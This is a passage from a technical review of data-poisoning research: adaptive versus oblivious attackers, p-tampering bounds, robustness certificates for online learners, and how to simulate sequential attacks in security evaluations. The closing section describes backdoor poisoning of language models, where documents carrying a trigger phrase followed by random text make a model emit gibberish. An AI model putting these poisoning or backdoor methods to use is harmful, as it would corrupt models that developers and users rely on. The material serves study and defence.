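$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\; \frac{d\nu^3}{\alpha^4},\; \min\left(\frac{d^{2/3}\nu^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\; \frac{d\nu}{\alpha^2}\right)\right).$$

With a million dimensions, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1% corruption, these formulas give 100,000 samples for clean data, about 215,000 against the oblivious adversary and a million against the adaptive one.

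Against the simple test, an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from pointing her samples in the direction of the clean samples' sum. Suppose the true mean is zero and there are 500,000 clean samples in a million dimensions. Their sum points in a random direction, and its squared length is about $5 \times 10^{11}$. A true mean of length 0.1 would add about $2.5 \times 10^9$ to that. An attacker who has seen the samples can imitate this shift by adding just two more of ordinary length, about 1,000 each, in the direction of the sum, which adds $2.8 \times 10^9$. An attacker who hasn't seen the data doesn't know that direction, and in so many dimensions any direction she picks is almost perpendicular to it. She would need about 50 samples, all pointing the same way, to have the same effect. Better tests filter out suspicious samples first, which reduces the adaptive attacker's advantage but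 doesn't remove it.

The separation holds even for append-only attackers, who can add samples but not change or delete them. It is compatible with the equivalence because Blanc and Valiant's theorem allows the sample to grow from $n$ to $n^4$ and beyond, while they restate the separation as a task that takes $n$ samples against the oblivious adversary and about $n^{4/3}$ against the adaptive one. The mean-testing result proves that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. For adversaries who delete samples, Blanc and Valiant give a simpler example in which a learner estimates how many equally likely values exist by checking how often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

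It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that needs only the larger number of samples required against an adaptive adversary, and present evidence that no fast test can use fewer, even against an oblivious one. If so, a defender with limited computing time needs no extra samples to handle an adaptive attacker. The difference also disappears if the task is to estimate the mean instead of testing it. Canonne and colleagues point out that where a gap exists, keeping the training data secret is a partial defence. Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness, which is right if a polynomial increase in data counts as little, but the increase may matter to a defender who would need five times as many samples.

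*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) studies learners that must estimate an unknown distribution belonging to a known class. It constructs a class that is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds samples but not when an adaptive one does, however much data the learner collects. The adaptive attacker adds the points that another adversary would have deleted from a sample of a different distribution, so the learner can't tell which of the two distributions produced its data.

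This doesn't contradict the equivalence, because the class is defined on an infinite domain, and subsampling requires a sample size that grows with the logarithm of the domain's size. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived. Any learner on a real computer has a finite domain, but the result shows that no proof could completely remove the dependence on the domain's size.

### Why the equivalence doesn't carry over to online learners

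These theorems apply to a learner that receives its complete sample at once. Subsampling protects this learner because the attacker must commit to all her points before the learner randomly selects a subset. An online learner updates before the attacker has finished, so she can choose later points in response to those updates. Blanc and colleagues exclude this case as a different kind of adaptivity.

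An operator could recover part of the protection by storing arrivals in a buffer and updating the learner on a random subsample, in random order. The clean samples in each buffer are fresh draws, so the theorem applies to each buffer separately. Within a buffer, an adaptive attacker gains at most $\varepsilon$ over one who picks a single distribution for the whole buffer, and the random order removes any benefit of injecting samples last.

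The attacker can pick the distribution for each buffer after seeing the model that the previous buffer produced. Against the centre-based detector, she would place each buffer's samples at the new edge of the ball and so keep her advantage. A small error of $\varepsilon$ per buffer may add up to $T\varepsilon$ over $T$ buffers.

The assumption that clean samples are independent also fails if the detector rejects points based on its current centre. Subsampling from the accepted points doesn't undo that selection, so the operator would have to subsample before filtering. If the attacker can see which samples the learner keeps, the guarantees require a finite Littlestone dimension, as described earlier.

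### What an attacker can always achieve at random positions

The results so far limit how much an attacker can gain from knowing the data. A separate line of work proves a lower bound on what a sequential attacker can achieve against any learner. In a $p$-tampering attack, the attacker controls each training example independently with probability $p$. She may replace an example she controls, knowing all the examples before it and none after it. The replacement must be correctly labeled, so nobody inspecting it could prove that it was malicious.

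Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, consider any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the training set. If its mean on clean data is $\mu$ and its variance is $v$, the attacker can raise the mean to at least

$$\mu + \frac{p\,v}{1 - p + p\mu},$$

less an error that she can make as small as she likes by computing longer. Suppose the quantity is 1 when a deterministic learner misclassifies a particular message and 0 otherwise. Then $v = \mu(1-\mu)$, and the bound simplifies to

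$$\frac{\mu}{1 - p(1 - \mu)}.$$

With $\mu = 10\%$ and $p = 5\%$, the attacker is guaranteed to raise the probability of an error to only about 10.5%, and with $p = 50\%$ to only 18%. This bound holds for every learner, and many learners are much easier to attack. For the XOR learner, it guarantees almost no increase from one in a million, but the attacker can achieve 5%. Still, a bound that covers every learner can't be much stronger. An earlier study by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that for some quantities even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't do much better.

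The attacker only needs to be able to run the learner, not understand it. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) describes a simple version of the attack. When an example falls under her control, the attacker draws a candidate from the clean distribution, completes the training set with random clean data, and trains a model. If the model makes the error she wants, she injects the candidate. Otherwise, she repeats the process with a new one. This selects each candidate in proportion to the chance that it leads to the error, given everything the learner has received so far. The attack is sequential, and each injected sample looks like ordinary data on its own.

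Their version also works if the attacker controls positions in blocks. For example, suppose 20 organisations contribute data and she controls one, picked at random. Each example is still hers with probability 5%, but she controls either all of an organisation's examples or none. The guaranteed increase falls by roughly half, to about $pv/2$.

An attacker who can choose which examples to replace is far more dangerous than one who can only change examples at random positions. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) shows that if she sees the whole training set of $n$ examples, she can turn a rare error into a nearly certain one by changing about $\sqrt n$ of them, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples that is on the order of a hundred, while a 5% tampering attack changes about 500 at random positions. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*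 (2018) gives an efficient attack whose success can still approach certainty even though the attacker decides whether to change each example knowing only that example and the ones before it. Choosing the positions therefore seems to matter more than knowing future examples. An append-only attacker can't carry out either attack because she can't replace what others contribute.

Correct labels limit how much an attacker can reduce a learner's overall accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that if some rule in the learner's class classifies everything correctly, and the learner can find a good rule from clean data, then it can also find one under $p$-tampering for any fixed $p$ below 1. The attacker's examples never contradict the correct rule, and the untouched examples still eliminate the bad ones. This guarantee may fail if the attacker can choose which examples to replace after seeing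 them. She could then replace every example from a rare but informative group, leaving the learner no data to distinguish two rules that disagree about that group. The guarantee still holds if she has to choose positions before seeing the examples.

### Certificates for a finished training set

A defender would prefer a limit that no attack can exceed. A certificate is a proof of such a limit, and most published certificates concern attackers who poison a data set once, before training. In the notation used earlier, with $J$ for the damage to the trained model, a certificate against $m$ added samples has the form

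$$J(D_0 \cup A) \le B \quad \text{for every set } A \text{ of at most } m \text{ samples}.$$

If the clean set $D_0$ is fixed and the learner is a batch learner, a certificate that covers every set of $m$ injected samples also holds, unchanged, against a sequential attacker. Her $m$ samples form one of those sets, even if she computed each from the earlier ones while watching the learner.

A guarantee that holds for all sets $A$ at once, with high probability over the random draw of $D_0$, is stronger than one that holds with high probability for each $A$ separately. The XOR learner has only the weaker guarantee. Adding strings chosen before the clean set is drawn leaves its failure probability at one in a million, but for every clean set there is a string that makes it fail. An evaluation that fixes the attack samples and then draws many clean sets can support only the weaker guarantee.

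A certificate can also stop applying when new clean data arrives during the attack. A limit computed for $D_0$ doesn't apply to $D_0 \cup C$, where $C$ is the new data, so the defender has to prove the limit for every $C$ that might arrive. If the learner filters clean samples with its current model, an attacker who sends only $m$ samples can also change which clean samples the learner keeps, and a certificate that only covers adding $m$ samples doesn't account for this.

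For an online learner, the certificate must cover every set of injected samples and every order in which they could arrive. It must also limit the damage done by intermediate models, because a detector that lets an intrusion through on Wednesday has failed even if it recovers by Friday. If the limit is $m$ samples per retraining and the detector retrains weekly, the attacker can inject $m$ more samples every week, each time starting from the already poisoned model.

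### Certificates against an attacker who keeps responding

Wang and Chaudhuri studied attacks on online learners in 2018 but left online defences to future work. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first general method for certifying learners against attackers who respond throughout training. Each arriving sample comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and is a clean draw otherwise. The attacker sees the learner's entire history and can send any sample in an allowed set, such as all samples below a certain length. The certificate bounds the long-run average of the damage $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the learner's current model.

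The method assigns each model a number $\lambda(\theta)$, which can be thought of as the future damage already built into that model. For any choice of the function $\lambda$, the average damage is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,a}\Bigl\{ J(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta') \mid \theta, a\bigr] - \lambda(\theta) \Bigr\},$$

where $a$ is the sample she would send and $\theta'$ the model after the next arrival. Over a long run, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out, so only the damage itself is left in the average. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for one that makes it small.

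The one-number learner described earlier shows how this works. Let its step size be $\eta$ and the damage $\theta$ itself. The clean samples average 0, and the attacker may send anything up to 1. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the expression in braces becomes

$$\theta + \frac{(1-\eta)\theta + \eta\nu a}{\eta} - \frac{\theta}{\eta} = \nu a \le \nu.$$

No attacker, however well informed, can keep the average above $\nu$, and an attacker who always sends 1 reaches that limit. The factor $1/\eta$ accounts for the delayed effects that a greedy attacker ignores, so the certificate also covers attacks that plan ahead. If the attacker can send any value up to $\theta + 1$, as it can against a centre-based detector, the same calculation with $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/(\eta(1-\nu))$ gives $\nu/(1-\nu)$, the bound Kloft and Laskov derived.

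For realistic learners the maximum is hard to compute. Bose and colleagues compute it for estimating the mean of bell-shaped data and for linear classifiers, using quadratic functions $\lambda$ and approximations that can loosen the limit. They also use the certificate to choose the learner's step size and regularisation strength. They search on related tasks for the settings that best trade off the loss on clean data against the certified damage, then apply them to the task at hand.

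The tests used pairs of image classes from three standard data sets, with 1% to 5% of the samples under attack. One task was to tell 1 from 7, with the settings chosen on four other pairs of digits. One simulated attacker flipped labels, and two followed gradients computed from the current model. The losses these attacks caused always stayed below the certificate, as they must if the proof is correct. The strongest possible attack does at least as much damage as the simulated ones and at most as much as the certificate allows, but nobody has computed where in that range it lies.

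A further experiment trained a linear reward model on human ratings of language-model answers for helpfulness and correctness. The model predicts the rating from features that a pretrained network extracts. Poorly chosen settings left it vulnerable to responsive attackers, and the certificates identified those settings. The guarantee covers only the linear part of such a system. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

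Their defence for mean estimation is harder to accept. It adds random noise to each update, and they report that this greatly reduced the error under attack. But an attacker who sees the whole history can subtract the noise and send the same samples she would have sent without it. The noise then adds its own variance to the squared error without reducing the attack's effect. This is consistent with the published formula, where the noise enters only through a term that can't be negative, so the certified limit is lowest with no noise. Regularisation has a clearer rationale, because it shrinks the model at every step and so limits how far any sequence of samples can push it.

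Like Kloft and Laskov's limit, the certificate assumes that each arriving sample is equally likely to come from the attacker, so it doesn't cover bursts of poisoned samples. It also limits only the long-run average damage, which can allow brief periods of much greater damage. The average may be the right measure for a reward model in constant use, but not for a detector that an intruder needs to fool only once.

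## Reordering attack generation in a security evaluation

Certificates exist for only a few learners, so most designers have to estimate the damage by simulating attacks. Biggio and colleagues give a general method for building the poisoned training sets these simulations need. The method draws every sample independently, which suits a fixed-distribution attack. To simulate a sequential attack, the designer has to reorder its steps.

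### The data model and its sampling algorithm

Their data model gives each training sample a class $Y$ (legitimate or malicious), a true-or-false value $A$ for whether the attacker has manipulated it, and a list of features $X$. The joint distribution is

$$p(X, Y, A) = p(Y)\,p(A \mid Y)\,p(X \mid Y, A).$$

The designer fills in the three factors by assuming how the attacker changes the class proportions, what share of each class she controls, and how she sets the features. If a spam filter trains on 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker controls a tenth of the spam, then $p(Y = \text{malicious})$ is 0.5, and $p(A = \text{true} \mid Y)$ is 0.1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The last factor is the ordinary distribution $p_{\mathcal D}$ for clean samples. The distribution of attack samples often has no formula, so the designer simulates a pool of them and draws from it.

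Cross-validation or bootstrapping first supplies pairs of clean training and test sets. Algorithm 1 then turns each clean training set into a poisoned one with $n$ samples. In slightly simplified notation, it runs as follows:

```
1  S ← empty set
2  for i = 1, ..., n
3      draw a class y from p(Y)
4      draw a (true or false) from p(A | Y = y)
5      draw features x from p(X | Y = y, A = a) if there is a formula,
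       otherwise with replacement from the pool for (y, a)
6      add (x, y) to S
7  end for
8  return S
```

For the spam filter, line 3 chooses spam or legitimate mail with equal probability. Line 4 returns "true" one time in ten for spam and always returns "false" for legitimate mail. Line 5 picks a real message of the chosen class for a clean sample, or a simulated one for an attack sample. Line 6 stores the result, and after 1,000 rounds about 50 of the stored messages are attack samples. If the attack affects test data, the designer builds the test set the same way.

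### Where it fails for a sequential attack

Line 5 needs a formula or a pool, and a sequential attacker has neither in advance because each of her samples depends on a training set that doesn't exist yet. If the designer built a pool by running the attack on the web filter once and storing its four requests, of 110, 120, 130 and 140 characters, line 5 would draw from them at random with replacement. The attack works only if all four requests arrive in increasing order, and four random draws have a 1 in 256 chance of producing that order.

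Biggio and colleagues mention that the designer does not need a pool when the simulation can produce any number of attack samples. Line 5 then generates each one when it is needed. This works for a spammer who fills messages with random dictionary words, but not for a sequential attacker, because $S$ is incomplete until the loop ends. With 5% attack samples, line 5 generates the first one in round 20 on average, so the attacker would compute it from about 19 clean messages, although the filter will train on about 950.

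Their solution takes one sentence, which amounts to this procedure:

```
1  for i = 1, ..., n: draw y_i from p(Y), then a_i from p(A | Y = y_i)
2  S ← empty set
3  for each i with a_i = false:
       draw clean features x_i of class y_i and add (x_i, y_i) to S
4  for each i with a_i = true, one at a time:
       compute x_i = f(S, y_i) and add (x_i, y_i) to S
5  return S
```

Line 4 is the rule $x_t = f(D_{t-1})$ with the label already chosen. When the attacker computes her first sample, $S$ already contains all the clean data, and each later sample also depends on the earlier attack samples. The reordering changes the procedure but not the formula for the data model, whose last factor should now also depend on $D_{t-1}$ for attack samples.

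As written, line 4 gives the attacker the learner's real training set. An attacker who simulates training privately would instead compute each sample from her substitute data and her own earlier samples, and the designer would then add that sample to $S$.

### Labels and numbers that the attacker can't adapt

Line 1 sets the label of every attack sample before the attack begins. If the attacker can choose her labels, she should be able to try each label at every step and keep the better one, so $f$ should return the label along with the features. If the defender's staff label the data by hand, the label depends on what the sample looks like, so the designer has to assign it after line 4 produces the features. Drawing labels first is right only when the attacker knows her label in advance and can't change it, as with an anomaly detector that treats all its training data as normal.

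Line 1 also sets the number of attack samples at random. If each of 1,000 training samples has a 5% chance of being an attack sample, the number averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so one repetition might simulate 43 and the next 57. A designer who wants to know how damage grows with the number of attack samples should set that number directly.

Some attackers add samples until the attack works, rather than choosing a number in advance. The *Chameleon* attacker, for example, adds copies of a record until her own models misclassify it. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* measures how hard it is to attack a given group by the number of attack samples needed. For such a study, line 4 should repeat until the damage reaches a chosen level, and the number of samples added becomes the result of the simulation. The designer still needs to set an upper limit, since some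 attacks never succeed.

Keeping the training set size $n$ constant is also a problem because attack samples then replace clean ones. If $n$ is 1,000, raising the attack share from 5% to 20% removes about 150 clean samples. An append-only attacker can't remove clean samples, so part of the measured damage would come from having less clean data. The evaluation should keep the clean set the same size and add the attack samples to it.

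### An online learner needs the order of arrival

Adding all the clean samples to $S$ first makes no difference to a batch learner. In reality, some of them might arrive after the attacker's last sample, so the procedure may give her more knowledge than she would have, but that is acceptable in a worst-case test.

Putting the clean data first can greatly change the result for an online learner. Suppose the centre-based detector, with the average-out rule and a window of 1,000, receives 10,000 requests, 500 of them from the attacker. If all the clean requests come first, the attacker's 500 samples arrive consecutively at the end and move the centre by half a radius. If her requests are spread randomly through the traffic, the formula from Kloft and Laskov's first model gives a displacement of 0.053 radii, so the simulation with clean data first would overstate the attack's effect almost tenfold.

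The mistake might go unnoticed with a detector that keeps all its data and starts from 1,000 clean points, because it would move about 0.047 radii in either order. With a learner whose steps shrink quickly, the error can be in the opposite direction, because late samples hardly affect the model.

An online learner therefore needs a loop that follows the traffic:

```
Start with a clean training set S and the model θ trained on it.
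1  for each arrival i = 1, ..., n
2      decide whether it comes from the attacker
3      if not, let z be the next clean sample in its original order;
       if so, compute z = f(S, θ)
4      if the learner accepts z, add z to S, remove whatever the
       learner would discard, and update θ
5      measure the damage done by θ
6  return all the measurements
```

This procedure is close to how Kloft and Laskov simulated mixed traffic. The attacker now sees only the samples that have already arrived, and the learner may reject both attack and normal samples. Line 5 measures every intermediate model because an intruder may exploit a damaged model before it recovers.

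Line 2 uses independent coin tosses, which model an attacker who sends a steady share of the traffic. To test a burst at night, the designer has to specify when the attacker's requests arrive. An attacker who chooses when to send requests needs a rule that can also return "wait". If the system retrains weekly, line 4 should only collect samples during the week and update $\theta$ at the end.

### The experiment in the 2014 paper

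Biggio and colleagues apply their method to spam filtering, identity checks by face and fingerprint, and the intrusion detector. None of these examples uses the reordered procedure, and the first two concern attacks on test data only.

The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a region containing most of its training data and flags anything outside it as suspicious. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the similarity between two packets falls as their byte frequencies diverge. The researchers trained on the first 20,000 legitimate packets from one day and tested on the first 20,000 from the next day and all 205 malicious samples. They scored each detector by the area under the curve that plots intrusions caught against false alarms, counting only false-alarm rates up to 10%.

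The close-fitting detector had $\gamma = 0.5$. It did slightly better on clean data but fell behind at about 1% attack samples. The smoother detector had $\gamma = 0.01$ and held up until about 30%. According to the paper, a large $\gamma$ produces a peak around each training sample, so a few copies of an intrusion in the training data are enough to make that intrusion look normal. A small $\gamma$ makes the model smoother, so isolated attack samples have little influence.

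The attack samples had exactly the same features as the malicious samples in the test set. Biggio and colleagues chose this as the best case for an attacker who wants those intrusions to get through. It also provided a ready-made pool for line 5, so Algorithm 1 worked without modification. The 30% figure is therefore not evidence about an attacker who computes each sample in turn against the smoother detector. She wouldn't be limited to copying intrusions, and might find samples with more influence on a smooth model.

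The comparison also uses only one pair of clean sets. The data contained 1,699,822 legitimate packets from five days, enough for 42 separate pairs of the same size. The researchers report a standard deviation for $\gamma = 0.5$ and describe the one for $\gamma = 0.01$ as negligible. With only one training period and one test period, these figures presumably measure how much the results varied between random draws from the same packets, rather than how much traffic differs from day to day.

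### What a security curve costs

Security evaluations usually report a curve of damage against attack strength. Suppose a designer uses five folds and wants results for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 attack samples. A generation step is the computation of one attack sample.

A greedy attacker's first ten samples are the same whether she plans to stop at ten or at fifty. The designer therefore generates 50 samples in each fold, and trains and tests a model after every tenth. This takes $5 \times 50 = 250$ generation steps. An attacker who plans for a known total may choose quite different samples for each one. In the median example, two tens achieve nothing and four succeed, so the first half of a good attack with four samples is a useless attack with two. The designer has to generate each size separately, which takes

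$$5 \times (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50) = 750$$

steps. At a minute per step, the greedy evaluation runs for a little over four hours and the other for twelve and a half. The ratio grows with the number of points on the curve. For $s$ equally spaced sizes it is $(s+1)/2$, so a result for every size from 1 to 50 would cost 25.5 times as much with separate planning.

Reusing the first part of an attack sequence is valid only if everything else stays the same. Algorithm 1 draws the clean samples with replacement, so a designer who reruns it for each attack size gets a different clean set each time, and a sequence computed with one clean set isn't valid for another. The designer should draw the clean samples once per fold and keep them fixed. If the attacker can't choose the labels, those should also be drawn once per fold and kept fixed.

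Testing only the greedy attack saves computation but is risky for an online learner, against which an attacker who planned ahead did far better than a greedy one. A compromise is to run the greedy attack at all five sizes and a planned attack only at 50 samples, which takes just 500 steps in total. If the two attacks differ little at 50 samples, running the planned attack at the intermediate sizes probably isn't worth the extra computation.

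The five points from one greedy sequence also depend on each other. An unusually effective first sample raises the whole curve. This dependence makes comparisons between sizes within a fold more precise, but a smooth curve from one fold is weak evidence of how another fold's curve would look.

### How many observations the evaluation contains

Because the attack is a function of the clean data, the designer has to generate it again in every fold. Each fold then gives one observation, however many attack samples it contains. (The example with 100 clean numbers showed the size of the possible error, a standard deviation of 0.1 where the formula for independent samples gives 0.02.)

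Suppose 50 attack samples raise the error rate by 6, 9, 7, 12 and 6 percentage points in five folds. The average increase is 8 points, and the standard deviation between folds is 2.5. Dividing by $\sqrt 5$ gives a standard error of 1.1 points, and the usual 95% interval for five observations is about 4.8 to 11.2 points. Treating all 250 attack samples as separate observations would give a standard error of 0.16, which is far too small.

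Even the figure of 1.1 is optimistic. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have three quarters of their samples in common, so the attacks computed from them will tend to resemble each other. If the results of two folds have correlation $\rho$, the real standard error exceeds the calculated one by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 4\rho}{1 - \rho}},$$

which is 2.4 for $\rho = 0.5$. Where there is enough data, separate clean sets avoid this. The 42 pairs of packet sets mentioned above would have no packets in common, though sets from the same day would still be alike.

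Some attacks are random, for example because they start from a randomly chosen sample. The designer can then run such an attack several times on each clean set and average the results, so that each clean set still counts as one observation.

### Keeping the attacker's data apart from the test set

Many attackers choose their samples by measuring damage on validation data. If the designer reports the damage on the same data, the estimate will be too high. Suppose the attacker tries 100 candidates that do no real harm, and the measured effect of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If these errors are independent, the best candidate will appear to raise the error rate by about 2.5 points, but the effect will disappear on fresh data. A sequential attacker makes such a choice at every step, so she can keep overfitting to her validation set.

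With 1,000 samples and five folds, a designer could use 600 samples for training, 200 for the attacker's validation set and 200 for the test in each fold. These sets should be separate unless the attacker cares about particular samples. If she wants to get one specific message through, for example, that message belongs in both her objective and the test, and the designer should repeat the evaluation with different messages.

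This separation is easy to get wrong. *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the open-source library SecML, demonstrates a poisoning attack on 300 artificial samples. The code first sets aside 100 samples for testing, but then draws 100 training and 100 validation samples from all 300 instead of the remaining 200. If the two draws were independent, about a third of the test samples would also be in the training set and another third would be in the attacker's validation set. Both draws use the same random seed, so the validation and test sets may even be identical.

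In the demonstration, 20 attack samples reduce accuracy from 94% to 88%, which is six more errors on 100 test samples. A single run without error bars is fine for showing how to use the software, but it would be an unreliable measurement even without the overlap.

### Replaying a sequence on other clean data

A designer can also measure how much the attacker gains from seeing the clean data. The attacker computes a sequence of samples for one clean set, and the designer injects it unchanged into another. The resulting damage shows how effective the samples are on a set they weren't fitted to.

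Suppose the centre-based detector starts with 100 clean numbers, keeps all its data and has a radius of 1. An attacker who places each of 25 samples at the edge of the current ball moves the centre by 0.222. If the samples generated for a clean set with mean −0.12, which begin 0.880, 0.890, 0.900, are injected into a set with mean 0.07, each one falls a little inside the edge and the centre moves by 0.184. Injecting the samples generated for mean 0.07 into the set with mean −0.12 fails completely. Those samples begin at 1.070, and the detector accepts nothing above 0.88, so it rejects all 25.

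A replayed list fails like this whenever the new set has a lower mean than the old one, which happens half the time. The table gives averages over many clean sets drawn from the same distribution.

| Attack samples | Average shift of the centre |
|---|---|
| Computed for this clean set | 0.222 |
| Replayed from another clean set | 0.10 |
| Cautious list prepared in advance | 0.18 |

The third attacker hasn't seen the clean numbers but knows roughly how much their mean varies. She prepares her list for a mean of −0.2, so about 98% of clean sets will accept it. Seeing the data seems to more than double the attacker's success compared with the replayed list, but adds only about a quarter compared with this cautious list. A replayed list performs badly partly because the attacker fitted it to the wrong set. The difference between the first two rows is therefore an upper limit on what that attack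 gains from seeing the clean data, and the designer should also test a list meant to work on many sets. The attacker could produce one by optimising against several substitute sets at once.

Replay leaves the relations between the attack samples intact. To test whether they matter, the designer can pool sequences from many clean sets and draw samples independently from the pool, as line 5 of Algorithm 1 would. Comparing these draws with a replayed sequence shows how much the attack gains from the relations between its samples. For the list that moved the centre by 0.184, independent draws would do about as well, because nearly all the samples lie inside the ball from the start, but in the web filter they almost always fail.

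Replay requires clean sets that don't overlap, so ordinary cross-validation folds are unsuitable for this test. The training set of the first fold contains the test data of the second, so a sequence computed in the first fold has already used samples on which the designer will measure the damage in the second.

### The footnote on bias and variance

In a footnote to Algorithm 1, Biggio and colleagues say it is reasonable to expect their estimates to have a bias and variance similar to those of cross-validation and bootstrapping, since the algorithm builds on these methods. They add that these errors are typically negligible compared with others, such as those from limited training data.

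The first claim is plausible for an attack that draws from a pool, but resampling measures how results vary between draws from that pool, not how they would vary with a different pool. In the intrusion experiment, repeated draws from one public collection add copies but no new intrusions.

The footnote comes before the reordered procedure, and Biggio and colleagues don't say that it applies there. It can't simply carry over, because in a sequential attack the clean set determines both what the learner would have learned without an attack and which attack samples are chosen. A different clean set may change the attacker's first choice and therefore every later one. The variance between folds can then be much larger than the variance of the clean error rate. It can also be small if the same attack works well on all clean sets, so the designer has to measure it.

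This evaluation also has biases that ordinary cross-validation doesn't. In the split with 600 training samples, 50 attack samples make up 7.7% of the poisoned set. If the designer finally trains on all 1,000 clean samples, the same 50 make up 4.8%, so the evaluation probably overstates the damage. Simulating only about 30 attack samples would keep the share at 4.8%, but would understate the damage if the attack's success depends on the number of samples. A search that stops at a local maximum also makes the attack look weaker than it could be, and adding folds doesn't correct this.

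The second claim in the footnote is not very reassuring. The errors described as larger include those from limited training data, and a sequential attacker can exploit chance patterns in a small training set. Still, the comparison between the two values of $\gamma$ doesn't require precise estimates, because the two detectors began to deteriorate at very different shares of attack samples.

### What current libraries do

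Software for security evaluations has mostly focused on attacks other than sequential poisoning. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which described itself as the first open-source library of its kind, included one attack on trained models. It listed poisoning as a possible extension and cited two of the three papers that Biggio and colleagues had given as examples of attacks with dependent samples.

A later library from the University of Cagliari, where Biggio and colleagues worked, does include poisoning. *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) describes the library, which has built-in functions for computing security curves. The code by Demontis and Biggio, in *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.poisoning.c_attack_poisoning*, handles support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. It keeps the attacker's validation data separate from the final evaluation data if the user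 supplies separate sets.

The program generates attack samples in a different order from the 2014 paper. By default, it copies as many training samples as the attack needs, changes the copies' labels, slightly perturbs their features and adds them all to the training set. It then optimises them one at a time, starting with the last. In a 50-sample attack, the other 49 are still unoptimised when the program works on the fiftieth, and are in their final positions when it reaches the first.

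This method is partly joint, because each sample depends on the other attack samples and not only on the clean data and the samples before it. The first ten samples of a fifty-sample attack are therefore not what the same program would have produced for a ten-sample attack. The program makes one pass through the samples by default, but the user can ask for more, which lets it revise early choices. As in the 2014 procedure, the attacker can't adapt the number of samples or their labels.

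The module by Biggio and Demontis that computes the security curve runs this attack for each size in turn. It starts each run from the samples finished for the previous size, which may shorten the search, but the attack still optimises every sample again. Sizes from 10 to 50 therefore take 150 optimisations in each fold, or 750 in five folds, as many as if each attack were planned separately. Each optimisation may retrain the classifier many times. The attack returns its finished samples as a data set, so a user could inject them into other clean data for a replay test with very little extra code.

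The newer SecML-Torch, which works with neural networks, selects the samples to poison when it creates the data set, either at random or from a list the user supplies (*Source code for secmlt.adv.poisoning.base_data_poisoning*). It applies one preset function to the features and another to the label. The result for one sample doesn't depend on the rest of the training set, so the order of generation doesn't matter. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has an attack of the same type, in which the user supplies a function that modifies given inputs.

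SecML-Torch's tutorial *Poisoning Attacks* shows how a contaminated baseline can mislead. It compares two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first is meant to be trained on normal data, but the code uses data from an earlier demonstration, in which a fifth of the images carry a white patch and the label 1. The second is trained on data in which half of the 0s and 1s have swapped labels. It gets only 3.5% of the 0s right, compared with 87% for the first, but its overall accuracy is higher, at 82% against 72%. The tutorial is therefore comparing two attacks. To measure the effect of the swapped labels, a designer would need a baseline trained on the same images with their correct labels.

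### Language models and fixed templates

The largest poisoning experiments on language models also use attack samples that don't depend on the current training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The attack was a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears, in this case by producing gibberish. Every attack document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random text.

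The attack worked on all the models with 250 such documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, so the number of attack documents mattered much more than their share. An evaluation based on $p(A \mid Y)$ sets the share. A designer who tested the smallest model at 0.0035% and applied the same percentage to the largest would therefore overestimate the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of more than 20.

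Algorithm 1 can simulate this attack by using the template instead of a formula in line 5. Given the template, the documents are independent of one another and of the clean data, so the designer can generate them in any order. The order in which the model receives them might still matter, because the model updates throughout training. To test this, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying the number of attack samples in each poisoned batch and how often those batches came. Neither made much difference, except that the attack needed more samples when each poisoned batch contained many. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

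The main experiments covered 24 combinations of model, amount of data and number of attack documents. Each combination had three runs with different random seeds, 72 in all, and the published bands show the lowest and highest results. Three runs are a lot for experiments this expensive, but a fourth run from the same distribution would still fall outside the band with probability one half. The similar results across many models are better evidence than the band for any single model.

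Souly and colleagues also attacked models during fine-tuning, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean samples, and highlight the median of five runs for each setting. When they mixed the attack samples randomly with the clean ones, the number of attack samples again mattered most. None of these experiments shows whether an attacker who chose each document based on the model's current state would need fewer than 250. Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses her samples first and that the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This assumption is realistic for a model trained once on text from the web.

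Testing a sequential attack at this scale would take a great deal of computation. If the attacker retrained the model after every document, a single sequence of 250 documents would require 250 training runs, more than three times as many as the main experiments used, and would yield one observation. Resuming from a saved model takes much less computation. Souly and colleagues ran some tests for only 100 to 300 steps from such a point, and the same method could compare an attacker who sees each intermediate model with one who uses a template. The comparison would apply only to that stage of training. In their tests, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the attack samples into the earlier batches.
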